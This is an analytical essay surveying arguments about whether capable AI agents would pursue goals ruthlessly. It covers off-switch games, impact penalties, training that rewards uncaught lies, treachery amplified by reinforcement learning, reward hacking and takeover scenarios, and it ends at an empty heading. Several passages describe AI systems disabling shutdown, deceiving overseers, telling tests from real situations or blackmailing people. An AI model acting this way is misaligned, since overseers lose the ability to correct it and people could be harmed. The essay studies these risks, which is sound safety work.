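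The same trade-off appears in "best-of-N" sampling, a common way of using language models. The model produces N answers, and a scoring system picks the one it rates highest. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it would be if the model answered only once, so the bound on harm is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a bound on the benefit. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of N will on average be at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than the average answer, even with perfect scoring. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises this bound only from about 3.0 to 4.3, while the bound on harm becomes a hundred times weaker. The paper recommends choosing among the answers pessimistically, which makes it less likely that the chosen answer scored high only because of a flaw in the scoring.

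A smoother version penalises an agent for departing from the baseline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a form in which the agent does best by multiplying each policy's baseline probability by e^(λ × score) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The number λ sets how much the score matters. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 2, no policy becomes more than about 7.4 times as likely as under the baseline. If λ is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which leaves little protection.

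### Impact penalties and targets

Bostrom allowed that an agent might stop if its final goal penalised plans with very wide effects on the world. In one version, by Armstrong and Levinstein, the agent predicts how the world would probably turn out if it had never existed, and incurs a large penalty for making things turn out very differently. This could help because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, if their robot had to keep every attribute its objective omits exactly as it was, any improvement in its objective would also be an improvement for people. They also point out that this is difficult, because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

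A general penalty on change avoids the need for a list, but the size of a change is a poor guide to how bad it is. A detour through a forest might alter far more of the landscape than demolishing one house, so the penalty could push the road agent towards demolition. A strong penalty would also rule out much of what people want from a capable machine, such as a cure for cancer.

In a project called SatisfIA, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues are trying to design agents that do not maximise. *Aspiration-based designs* (Jacobs, 2024) describes agents whose goals are constraints to satisfy, which the project calls "aspirations". *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* explains the simplest case, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. An agent asked for an expected million paperclips therefore has no reason to make more.

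An agent can reach a target in more than one way. If the road agent's target is 97, it can build the detour, which is worth 97. It can also toss a coin to decide between demolishing the house, worth 99, and buying the household out, worth 95, because those two average 97. The researchers therefore want explicit safety criteria for choosing among these options. That is sensible, but the criteria then have to protect the household, and they have to mention whatever is at risk. A modest target also doesn't by itself remove the agent's reason to resist someone who threatens to switch it off before it reaches the target.

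### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people revise the robot's objective as it works. They show that this can guarantee steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and people correct its objective before it makes too large a change. The robot must also allow these revisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would allow people to intervene.

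Their robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. In Russell's example, a robot named Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

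Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for her, asking her is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off. Asking is better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot's incentive to ask grows with its uncertainty, and disappears if it is certain. If it is certain the action is good and thinks the person might make a mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch. People would sometimes want this. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

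In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the result needs stronger assumptions than it seems to. Asking is valuable because the agent learns from it, but some agents would rather not learn. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly may do the same. Neth thinks any advanced system should have some doubt about its updating, because perfect updating is computationally intractable in general.

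Neth's other argument is about people who don't say what they really want. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking would be worth 40.5 if her answers were perfectly reliable. If there is a probability ε that she gives the wrong answer, asking is worth:

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

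When ε is above about 1.2%, this is less than 40, so Rob books the hotel without asking. Rob could also listen to Alice and then ignore what she says, which would be no better for her.

The threshold is so low partly because even the worst booking is only a minor nuisance to Rob. If the bad cases averaged −100 instead of −5, booking without asking would be worth 30.5, and Rob would ask unless at least about one in five of Alice's answers were wrong. A robot that takes the possibility of disaster seriously can therefore defer to quite unreliable people. But whether it does depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and Neth points out that getting those right may be as hard as writing down the correct goal, which is the problem the off-switch game was supposed to avoid. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that if the person is imperfectly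 rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

The game also gives the robot a goal that an indifferent agent doesn't have. Rob defers to Alice because it wants her to be happy with the hotel. A road agent that didn't care about the household could be as unsure as Rob about what the people it affects want, but it would have no reason to ask them.

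## The objection that pursuit at all costs is assumed

An agent that is indifferent to people will use their land or their atoms whenever it gains by doing so. It is much less clear that anyone would build such an agent, and Thorstad thinks that writers on AI risk usually assume this instead of supporting it. He is objecting to the argument about seeking power, but his objection also applies to premise 3 of the obstacle argument, that the agent's goal gives people no weight.

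### From "useful" to "at any cost"

Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue gives three claims. Bostrom's thesis combines the first two, but Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
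- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose power.

Thorstad doesn't dispute goal realization. Some defenders, including Dung, define instrumental convergence as goal realization alone, so a reader can accept their thesis without expecting any agent to seek power.

An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help with a goal, since agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He assumes that he would escape punishment, so his only reasons not to do it come from his own values, which lead him to weigh the harm to other people against the money. He admits that he sometimes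 compromises his scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain.

The claim that agents will pursue their goals catastrophically is stronger still. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. It is hard to know who is right because nobody has ever been able to take control securely.

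The obstacle argument has the same gaps, but the bank case shows only that an agent with scruples can pass up something useful. To predict what a machine will do, we need to know how much weight its training has led it to give to people.

### Two ways to give people too little weight

Misalignment alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. Thorstad notes that a system would be misaligned if it put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He describes two much worse faults. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs humanity's loss of power.

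The road agent with a 5-point penalty for killing the household values demolition at 94 and builds the detour at 97. If training had left it with a penalty of only 1, demolition would be worth 98 and the agent would choose it. That is underweighting. For an example of swamping, keep the penalty at 5 and make the road worth 1,000 times as much:

| Option | Original road | Road worth 1,000 times as much |
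|---|---|---|
| Demolish the house with the people inside | 99 − 5 = 94 | 99,000 − 5 = 98,995 |
| Build a detour | 97 | 97,000 |

The agent dislikes killing the household as much as before, but the detour now loses it 2,000 points of road value instead of 2. It switches to demolition once the road is worth more than two and a half times its original value.

In any single choice, a smaller penalty and a more valuable road have the same effect, because only the ratio of penalty to gain matters. But swamping is harder to detect in testing. While the agent with a penalty of 1 demolishes the first occupied house on its route, the agent with a penalty of 5 passes every trial on ordinary roads, so its engineers discover the problem only when the stakes are high.

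Swamping also requires the stakes to grow faster than the harm. If the more valuable road ran through 1,000 occupied houses, the penalties would total 5,000. Demolition would then be worth 94,000 and a detour around all the houses 97,000, so the agent would build the detour. However, the number of people who could be harmed is limited, while an agent able to build beyond the Earth might have a goal with no comparable limit.

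A designer can prevent swamping by bounding the agent's utility. Let x be the value of a road on the original scale, and suppose the agent's utility from it is:

U(x) = 200x / (x + 100)

This rises with x but never reaches 200. Before the penalty, demolition now beats the detour by about 1 point for the original road and by about 0.004 for the road worth 1,000 times as much. A penalty of 5 is enough to make the detour the better option in both cases.

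That penalty would not be enough if there were no detour and the agent had to choose between a very valuable road and no road. Demolition would then be worth almost 195. A penalty of 200 would protect the household even in that case, because no road can be worth 200. Without the bound, a valuable enough road would outweigh any finite penalty. As with any finite penalty, the designer would have to make it much larger to keep the agent from accepting serious risks to the household. Bounding the value of the road does not protect the household if the agent gives them no weight.

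### Whether training would produce such an agent

Defenders of the argument give two main reasons to expect bad weights. The first is that engineers often reward something easier to measure than what they want. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The second is that a goal that works well in training may work badly elsewhere. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

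Thorstad accepts that faults like these will occur and that some will go undetected, especially if a system has a reason to hide its goals, but he doubts that they will be severe enough. Russell's cancer machine is alarming because it takes a crude instruction literally, whereas language models understand a good deal of what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused because that would cause unnecessary harm. He also expects broader training to reduce the range of mistakes, and notes that many known examples involve very simple systems.

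The cancer test shows that the model understood the moral objection, but an agent can understand an objection without being motivated by it, as Dung's paperclip machine illustrates. The refusal is probably also some evidence that training made the model inclined to refuse, but it doesn't show how strong that inclination is or whether it would survive in a real task with much more at stake. For example, if asked about an ordinary road, the road agent with a penalty of 5 could truthfully say that it would rather build a detour.

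The simple examples are also more worrying than Thorstad suggests. The tomato agent seems to have given no weight to what its designers cared about, and it did little damage only because it lacked the power to do more. Thorstad is right, however, that it could not learn why watering mattered, while a system trained on most of what people have written could. These examples establish that training can go badly wrong, but they don't establish how often it would leave a much more knowledgeable system indifferent to people.

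### Agents with many goals

Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea that an agent has one overriding goal. He argues that evolution gave organisms a huge variety of partly inconsistent values that respond to different situations. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. When one value pushes an organism towards an extreme action, others tend to restrain it. Heylighen thinks a truly intelligent machine would need similar flexibility, and that an obsession with paperclips would confine it to a very small niche.

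Yudkowsky has replied to this kind of objection that the result would be the same whether a superintelligence wanted only paperclips or a hundred different things. This is right if none of the hundred things involves people. A road agent that also wanted elegant bridges, quiet tarmac and low fuel bills would have to balance all of these goals, but it would still give the household no weight. To protect the household reliably, at least one of the agent's goals has to concern people.

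Heylighen expects this because language models learn from human writing, which contains human values as well as human knowledge. He argues that there is zero probability of a model proposing human flesh as a raw material when asked to design a highly productive paperclip factory, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. That is too confident, as another of his examples suggests. In it, an AI trying to save a user from dismissal might look for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss, who is an obstacle to its goal of helping the user. Heylighen thinks that guardrails can prevent obvious wrongs like this one. But he also warns that stronger pressure to maximise a single measure makes a system more likely to exploit loopholes, so his reassurance is weakest for systems whose training rewards results above all.

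He also argues that no agent could eliminate every obstacle. A paperclip machine would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and software bugs as well as every person alive, and its solutions would interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal would keep out termites but introduce rust. Even a chess game of 60 turns, with 30 possible moves at each turn, has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than any computer could search.

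This shows that an agent cannot eliminate every possible obstacle, but the road agent needs to remove only one house, and it already knows where the house is. It can do that without identifying every other possible obstacle. Heylighen argues that an agent can avoid endless searching only by having values that determine what is relevant. But those values can concern the task alone. A chess program, for example, can select which moves to consider without giving any weight to its opponent's feelings.

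### Agents whose goals change

Another version of the objection is that an agent may want only one thing at a time, but what it wants can change. For example, a machine might want to clear the ground after surveying a route, to lay gravel after clearing the ground, and to pave after laying gravel. On ordinary routes, it behaves exactly like a machine that wants a finished road from the beginning, so training that rewards only finished roads can't distinguish between them. If an occupied house stands in the way, the machine that wants a finished road looks for the best way past it, but the one that wants each step in turn might do almost anything, including stop.

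Some people go further and argue that a trained agent's goals will probably vary with the situation, because far more possible utility functions vary this way than stay constant. Thorstad rejects this kind of counting when defenders of the power argument use it, and it is no better evidence here of what training will produce.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the related idea that an advanced AI might follow many competing rules of thumb, each applying in certain situations. They reply that planning is such a flexible way to solve problems that we should expect a generally intelligent system to plan, even if its training never explicitly required it. They also argue that a planner would recognise the value of power. Even a system that doesn't plan could be dangerous, because training selects rules of thumb for their usefulness, and some useful ones might involve seizing power.

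This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that imperfect rationality makes an agent harmless, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, who can plan well and knows what he could do with the money in the bank. They also argue that a much more capable agent would gain a great deal by disempowering humanity and find it easy. This comparison of gains with effort leaves out whatever the agent would lose because people matter to it.

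An agent whose goals change over time might abandon a dangerous plan that takes decades, but it would be less likely to abandon one that takes an afternoon, such as demolishing a house.

### Pinker and Boudry

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that an agent willing to sacrifice everything to one goal would not be very intelligent. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he describes an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He considers such stories self-refuting because they assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would foolishly give it control without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter would fail to understand what people meant. In his view, the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence".

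But the best reply is in the same extract, where Pinker accuses people who fear a robot uprising of confusing intelligence with motivation, since "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". If so, intelligence can help a machine balance its goals but can't supply a missing one. An AI that wanted a steady water level and cheap electricity might balance them very well and still flood the town. Pinker's point about understanding what people mean is stronger for a machine whose goal is to do what they mean, because greater intelligence would make it better at avoiding such mistakes.

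He makes a separate argument in an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, where he calls a machine that pursued one goal and ignored every other "artificially stupid" and says that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power. This prediction is reasonable for faults that appear in testing, but it is much less reassuring about swamping, because the agent would behave well until someone gave it a valuable enough project.

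Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by his description of most doom scenarios as preposterous, starting with the one in which a paperclip maximiser uses our bodies as raw materials. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI builds factories around people for about three months and then kills nearly everyone. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the scenario's explanation that the AI finds people "too much of an impediment". That would give the AI a motive to kill people, but it would do so only if it valued their lives less than what it gained by removing them.

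*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) answers Pinker's doubts about superintelligence by pointing to the steady improvement of OpenAI's GPT models. Alexander says that Pinker expected basic failures to persist, but that later models overcame them, and a recent one solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. This is strong evidence that machines will become extremely capable, but it doesn't show how much weight they will give to people.

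In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that predictions of AI domination assume machines will have the kind of goals that evolved creatures have. He thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. Evolved creatures have drives that don't depend on the situation and that belong to a self with a deep impulse to survive, whereas a programmed system has narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on the situation, and it has no desire to preserve itself. A language model that nobody is using, for example, will sit idle forever.

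Boudry and Heylighen both expect machines to be less single-minded than the argument's proponents assume. They disagree about the evolved drives of living things, which Boudry describes as constant and non-negotiable and Heylighen as inconsistent and dependent on the situation. Biology alone therefore seems a poor guide to which kind of mind would pursue a goal at any cost.

Boudry's distinction weakens the prediction that an AI would seek power in order to survive, but it weakens the obstacle argument less, because an agent building a road needs no self or survival instinct to demolish a house. A narrow target might make demolition more likely, since a target that covers only the road leaves out the people in the house. A commenter on Boudry's essay also points out that chatbots have given way to agents that pursue goals, and that they do so over periods that have been growing quickly. The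 AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that describing AI systems in terms of drives and motivations helps predict what they do. If so, people near the road have reason to describe the agent that way, even if it doesn't want anything in Boudry's sense.

### The burden of proof

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument from misalignment to takeover is credible, and say establishing it would ultimately require extensive empirical evidence. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs a strong argument, and that its defenders need to say much more about how AI systems work, what they can learn and how people will train them. Neither side treats catastrophic goal pursuit as established.

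They differ more over what to do in the meantime. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung imagine that superintelligent aliens are on their way to Earth with the power to enslave or annihilate us, and that every argument about what they want is flawed. Few people would be comforted by the possibility that the aliens come in peace. The comparison works best for an AI that its developers don't understand. Unlike the aliens, an AI learns from data that people choose, and they can test it before giving it any power. That should lower the estimated risk, but the amount depends on how well the tests predict behaviour at higher stakes.

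Thorstad's third claim requires a "wide range" of ruthless agents, but a single one might be dangerous enough if it were sufficiently powerful. Suppose each of 1,000 separately trained systems had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of giving people far too little weight. The chance that at least one did so would be about 63%. Real systems may share training methods and therefore faults, in which case the chances wouldn't be independent. Even a rare fault can matter, though a single ruthless system might have to contend with 999 others.

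According to Pinker, Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. A much lower figure would still justify considerable effort to prevent it, but it would need some support, because anyone can describe a disaster and assign it a small probability. Boudry warns that precaution can do harm too. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he takes seriously the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

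Those who say that a coherent and very capable agent will pursue its goal at all costs bear the burden of proving that general claim, and they have not met it. They have described credible ways in which training could produce an agent that gives people too little weight, but neither they nor their critics have shown whether this is likely. A developer who wants to give a particular agent great power still needs evidence that it gives people enough weight, including when it has far more to gain by harming them than it ever had in testing.

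## Whether high capability requires ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes the most direct attempt to meet that burden. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that unless someone invents a way to prevent it, a superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this helps it, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. Byrnes agrees that this is a strange and specific thing to expect, so he tries to give a positive reason for it.

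### Two explanations for impressive results

Suppose an AI can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new science. Random actions would practically never achieve such things, so there must be some explanation of how the AI finds actions that do. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice:

- *Imitation.* The AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do, and does that.
- *Search over outcomes.* The AI wants certain things to happen, and searches for actions that will bring them about.

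Imitation doesn't make an AI ruthless by default, because the people it imitates mostly aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. Search is different because it looks for whatever achieves the objective, so an AI searching for a way to make a person happy might forcibly drug them.

Byrnes also thinks that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. If language models remain imitators, they will never become superintelligent, and developers will eventually build some other kind of system that does. If someone does make language models superintelligent, it will be by turning them into powerful searchers. He expects the superintelligent system to be ruthless in either case.

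Commenters asked how he knew there were only two explanations. He answered that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doubts it leads to superintelligence, and he thinks he would have heard of any other promising approach. A more serious difficulty is that an AI could combine the two, searching for ways to achieve its goals while having scruples it picked up from people.

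Humans are searchers with scruples, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts that evolution built into the brain. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that his research tries to work out how those instincts operate and how an AI might have something similar. He thinks a solution probably exists, though it might depend on growing up in a human body and a human community. So even in his view, high capability doesn't require ruthlessness, but he claims that nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable AI that isn't ruthless.

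### Soares on long tasks

Nate Soares reaches a similar conclusion in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argues that a system can finish a long project in an unpredictable world only if it returns to its target whenever something goes wrong. He says that a system "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense, regardless of how it works internally.

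A capable agent may not want what its trainers intended. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good meals and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. Soares expects training on long tasks to produce an agent that can remove obstacles of many kinds and has goals nobody chose. He says people who try to shut it down would be "just another wrench", meaning one more obstacle.

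This last step needs an extra assumption. The road agent with a 5-point penalty for killing the household would keep building after a flood, a strike or a shortage of cement. It wants the road in Soares's sense as much as the indifferent agent does, and the two act differently only when they reach the occupied house. A reviewer of Soares's post similarly argues that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that the second desire could outweigh the first when they conflict. The reviewer adds that developers might instead build the first desire so that betraying people never looks attractive, or keep people involved in long projects rather than leaving the projects to an AI.

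Still, Soares's argument is a good reason not to take much comfort from systems that give up easily, because such a system may have no values that would stop it from causing harm if it were more persistent.

### Whether search excludes scruples

A search ranks plans by a score, and the score can depend on the agent's actions as well as their results. The axioms of coherence allow this, as the road agent with a penalty shows. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that a planner maximises its own internal evaluation, which could in principle depend on concepts such as obedience, prudence or keeping promises.

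Byrnes mainly objects that training won't reliably produce such a score. Trainers can reward or punish only what they notice, so an AI that is supposed to learn that lying is bad may instead learn that getting caught is bad. Suppose each lie earns 10 points, and trainers catch 25% of lies and subtract 20 points for each one they catch. Lying then earns 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 5 points on average, so training encourages it. If the trainers caught 60% of lies, lying would lose 2 points on average, and training would discourage it. But an agent that could predict which lies they would catch could tell only the others and earn the full 10 points each time.

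Another commenter replied that secretly breaking rules might not be worthwhile if there are few chances to do it and the punishment is severe. People who pretended to care about their friends while exploiting them would probably end up with fewer close friends. Unlike friends, an AI's overseers can also see everything it does, study its internal workings and rerun situations with small changes. Byrnes answers that people find pretence draining because most of them aren't sociopaths, and that a capable AI could often tell a test from a real situation.

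He also argues that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a scrupulous one, so it should never earn less reward. If copying carries no penalty, training won't favour scruples. But when both kinds of agent earn the same reward, training also doesn't push an AI that starts out with scruples to lose them, so what the AI learned before this training matters a great deal.

### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

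Developers train a language model to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and better at tasks. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes how reinforcement learning might change the model's character. He divides its behaviour into three types: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that turns to betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as incoherence or bad temper. Human writing contains much more of the first type than the second. Training on people's ratings removes most of the incoherence and bad temper, but raters can't distinguish the two nice types, so their ratio stays the same. Developers then reward the model for succeeding at tasks with checkable answers, and Byrnes expects this to favour betrayal because it rewards success by any means.

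How fast this happens depends on how much treachery helps. Suppose reliably nice behaviour starts out nine times as common as treacherous behaviour. If each round of training doubles the frequency of treachery relative to niceness, treachery becomes more common after four rounds. If each round raises it by only 1%, that takes about 220 rounds. If treachery gives no advantage, the ratio stays the same, and if trainers catch enough of it, the ratio shifts towards niceness. Byrnes compares this to an exchange rate between niceness and competence. He thinks developers can lose less niceness for each gain in competence by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can reduce the loss to zero.

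He also gives some partly made-up figures to explain why reinforcement learning has so far mattered less than imitation. A model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after imitating human writing, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after training on checkable tasks. On these figures, its chance of success doubles about 156 times during imitation and only about eight times during reinforcement learning. But those eight doublings multiply the chance by about 300, and the same amount of selection could take a ruthless way of solving problems from one attempt in 1,000 after imitation to nearly one in three. Reinforcement learning could therefore change a model's character even if imitation accounts for nearly all of its ability.

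So far, the character seems to have survived fairly well. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* accepts that Anthropic's model Claude has kept a somewhat similar personality through this kind of training, but doubts that it would survive much more of it. In a debate about *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that a model that cared only about reward would waste effort on tricks that succeed in training but obviously fail elsewhere. This would make it nearly useless in everyday work, which isn't what users experience. Another participant thinks this argument relies too heavily on personal experience, and tests of current models give more mixed results.

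In the longer run, Byrnes worries about AI systems that keep learning without people. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years and opening it to find entire new sciences. To develop those sciences, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would compound. That way of deciding would act as an objective. After enough learning, he argues, pursuing that objective would overwhelm whatever niceness the models had learned from people.

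A commenter suggested continuing to train the models' character throughout. If human writing supplied one unit of learning and each century in the box added another, the human share would fall to 1% after 99 centuries. If 5% of the new learning were about character, that share would never fall below 5%. The commenter thinks this is more likely than not to keep a model nice, partly because people also interpret new experiences through the values they already have. But 5% might be too little, or it might only teach the models to hide their ruthlessness. Both arguments are weakest here, because nobody has built such a box and Byrnes himself doubts that language models could do what it would require.

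### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Byrnes (2026) doubts that language models can handle new concepts well. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a model only on writing that doesn't depend on linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices, and then giving it a shelf of linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that the model couldn't build on them, because each concept depends on many others that it has never absorbed. He thinks writing notes to itself wouldn't help, because the notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks. Another participant replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes that it did understand. Byrnes also said that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models were not coming up with useful new conceptual frameworks.

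That was in March. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September, 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

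These results make it very hard to argue that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's mathematical results, in general, into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a counterexample, and if it is a new use of known techniques, then such uses can solve problems that no one could solve for more than 160 years.

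The proofs don't meet the sealed-box standard, however. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Scientific American reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, also working with Anthropic's models, used an approach from two other mathematicians in their work on fluid equations. Both projects also had a program that could check each step, which a new science usually lacks. Byrnes could therefore still be right that language models won't build one new science on top of another by themselves, though this looks less likely than it did in March.

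The proofs provide almost no evidence about ruthlessness, because proving a theorem doesn't put anyone in harm's way. A ruthless mathematician and a scrupulous one could submit the same code. Byrnes himself is happy for ruthless searchers to play chess or design chips.

These results are more informative when combined with how the same models treat people. If search took these models well beyond human knowledge and they still have scruples, search and ruthlessness are less closely linked than Byrnes thinks. If imitation took them that far, it has fewer limits than he thinks. Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model without any imitation and it turned out not to be ruthless. He might also be confused if models regularly achieved things that would be astronomically unlikely after imitation alone, even with the cleverest ways of drawing out answers. To judge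 whether the Riemann proof is such an achievement, someone would have to estimate how likely Claude was to find it before reinforcement learning.

### Carlsmith's reply

Soares and Yudkowsky expect training to leave AI systems with strange motives, and a superintelligence to remake the world to suit those motives. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that strange motives would be disastrous in an AI that optimised the long-term future as hard as it could, but he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. He wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. This requires motives about what to do now. An AI with such a motive against lying would refuse to tell one lie today even if refusing meant it would tell five next week. It could still work on a ten-year project if someone asked it to,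 because it would be following instructions.

Carlsmith argues that these motives can be somewhat wrong and still keep people safe. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. This AI is safe if the two also match in the dangerous situations it meets. Even where they don't, it may just do something odd instead of trying to take over. He compares this with recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photo, which takes a less exact idea of a cat than making the most catlike image possible. Searching for that extreme with a slightly wrong idea can produce an image far from any real cat.

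Carlsmith also denies that a single ambitious goal is enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. The AI would have to want power more than it disliked the acts involved and the risk of failing, and it might find its best harmless option nearly as good. Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor assumption for AI systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, and he hopes that such systems could help make their successors safe. Much of his disagreement with Byrnes is therefore about which AI systems to consider, since Byrnes is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that can do almost anything.

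### The nearest permitted plan

The main difficulty that Carlsmith concedes is that an agent may obey its scruples and still find a harmful plan that they don't forbid. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Suppose the road agent has an absolute rule against demolishing an occupied house, but otherwise gives the household no weight:

| Plan | Value to the agent |
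|---|---|
| Demolish the house with the people inside | 99 (forbidden) |
| Cut off the water until the household leaves, then demolish | 98 |
| Dig beside the house until the council evacuates it, then demolish | 97.5 |
| Build a detour | 97 |

The agent cuts off the water, and if its designers forbid that too, it starts digging. It builds the detour only after they have thought of and forbidden every harmful plan worth more than 97.

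The number of such plans matters a great deal. Suppose an agent's scruples catch 99% of harmful plans, and whether they catch one plan is independent of whether they catch another. If n harmful plans are better for the agent's goal than its best harmless plan, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 10% for ten plans, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. A more capable agent will usually think of more plans, so the same scruples protect people less well.

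This also weakens Carlsmith's comparison with cat photos. A program that misjudges 1% of photos will get about 1% wrong in use, as long as nobody picks the photos to fool it. A planner picks the best plan that its scruples allow. If harmful plans tend to work better than harmless ones, it will tend to pick the harmful plans that its scruples wrongly allow, even though it isn't trying to evade its scruples.

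People can reduce the danger by leaving the agent with fewer harmful options. An agent that controls only a paving machine can't cut off anyone's water. They can also give it broader scruples, such as a rule against any plan that leaves the household worse off without their consent. This would cover both the water and the digging. But the agent's misses would be less independent, because it would apply one concept to every plan, and if it misunderstood that concept, many harmful plans might get through together. Carlsmith hopes that people will be able to get an AI to follow the general idea behind good behaviour instead of listing forbidden acts, and that other AI systems will help them find gaps in their instructions.

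An agent might also build a second agent that lacks its scruples and let that one lie instead, or come to understand the world so differently that its old concept of a lie no longer applies. Carlsmith thinks his approach could work despite all this, but he finds the idea of relying on powerful AI systems with strange motives extremely scary and wants researchers to urgently seek an alternative.

### What each camp thinks the other misses

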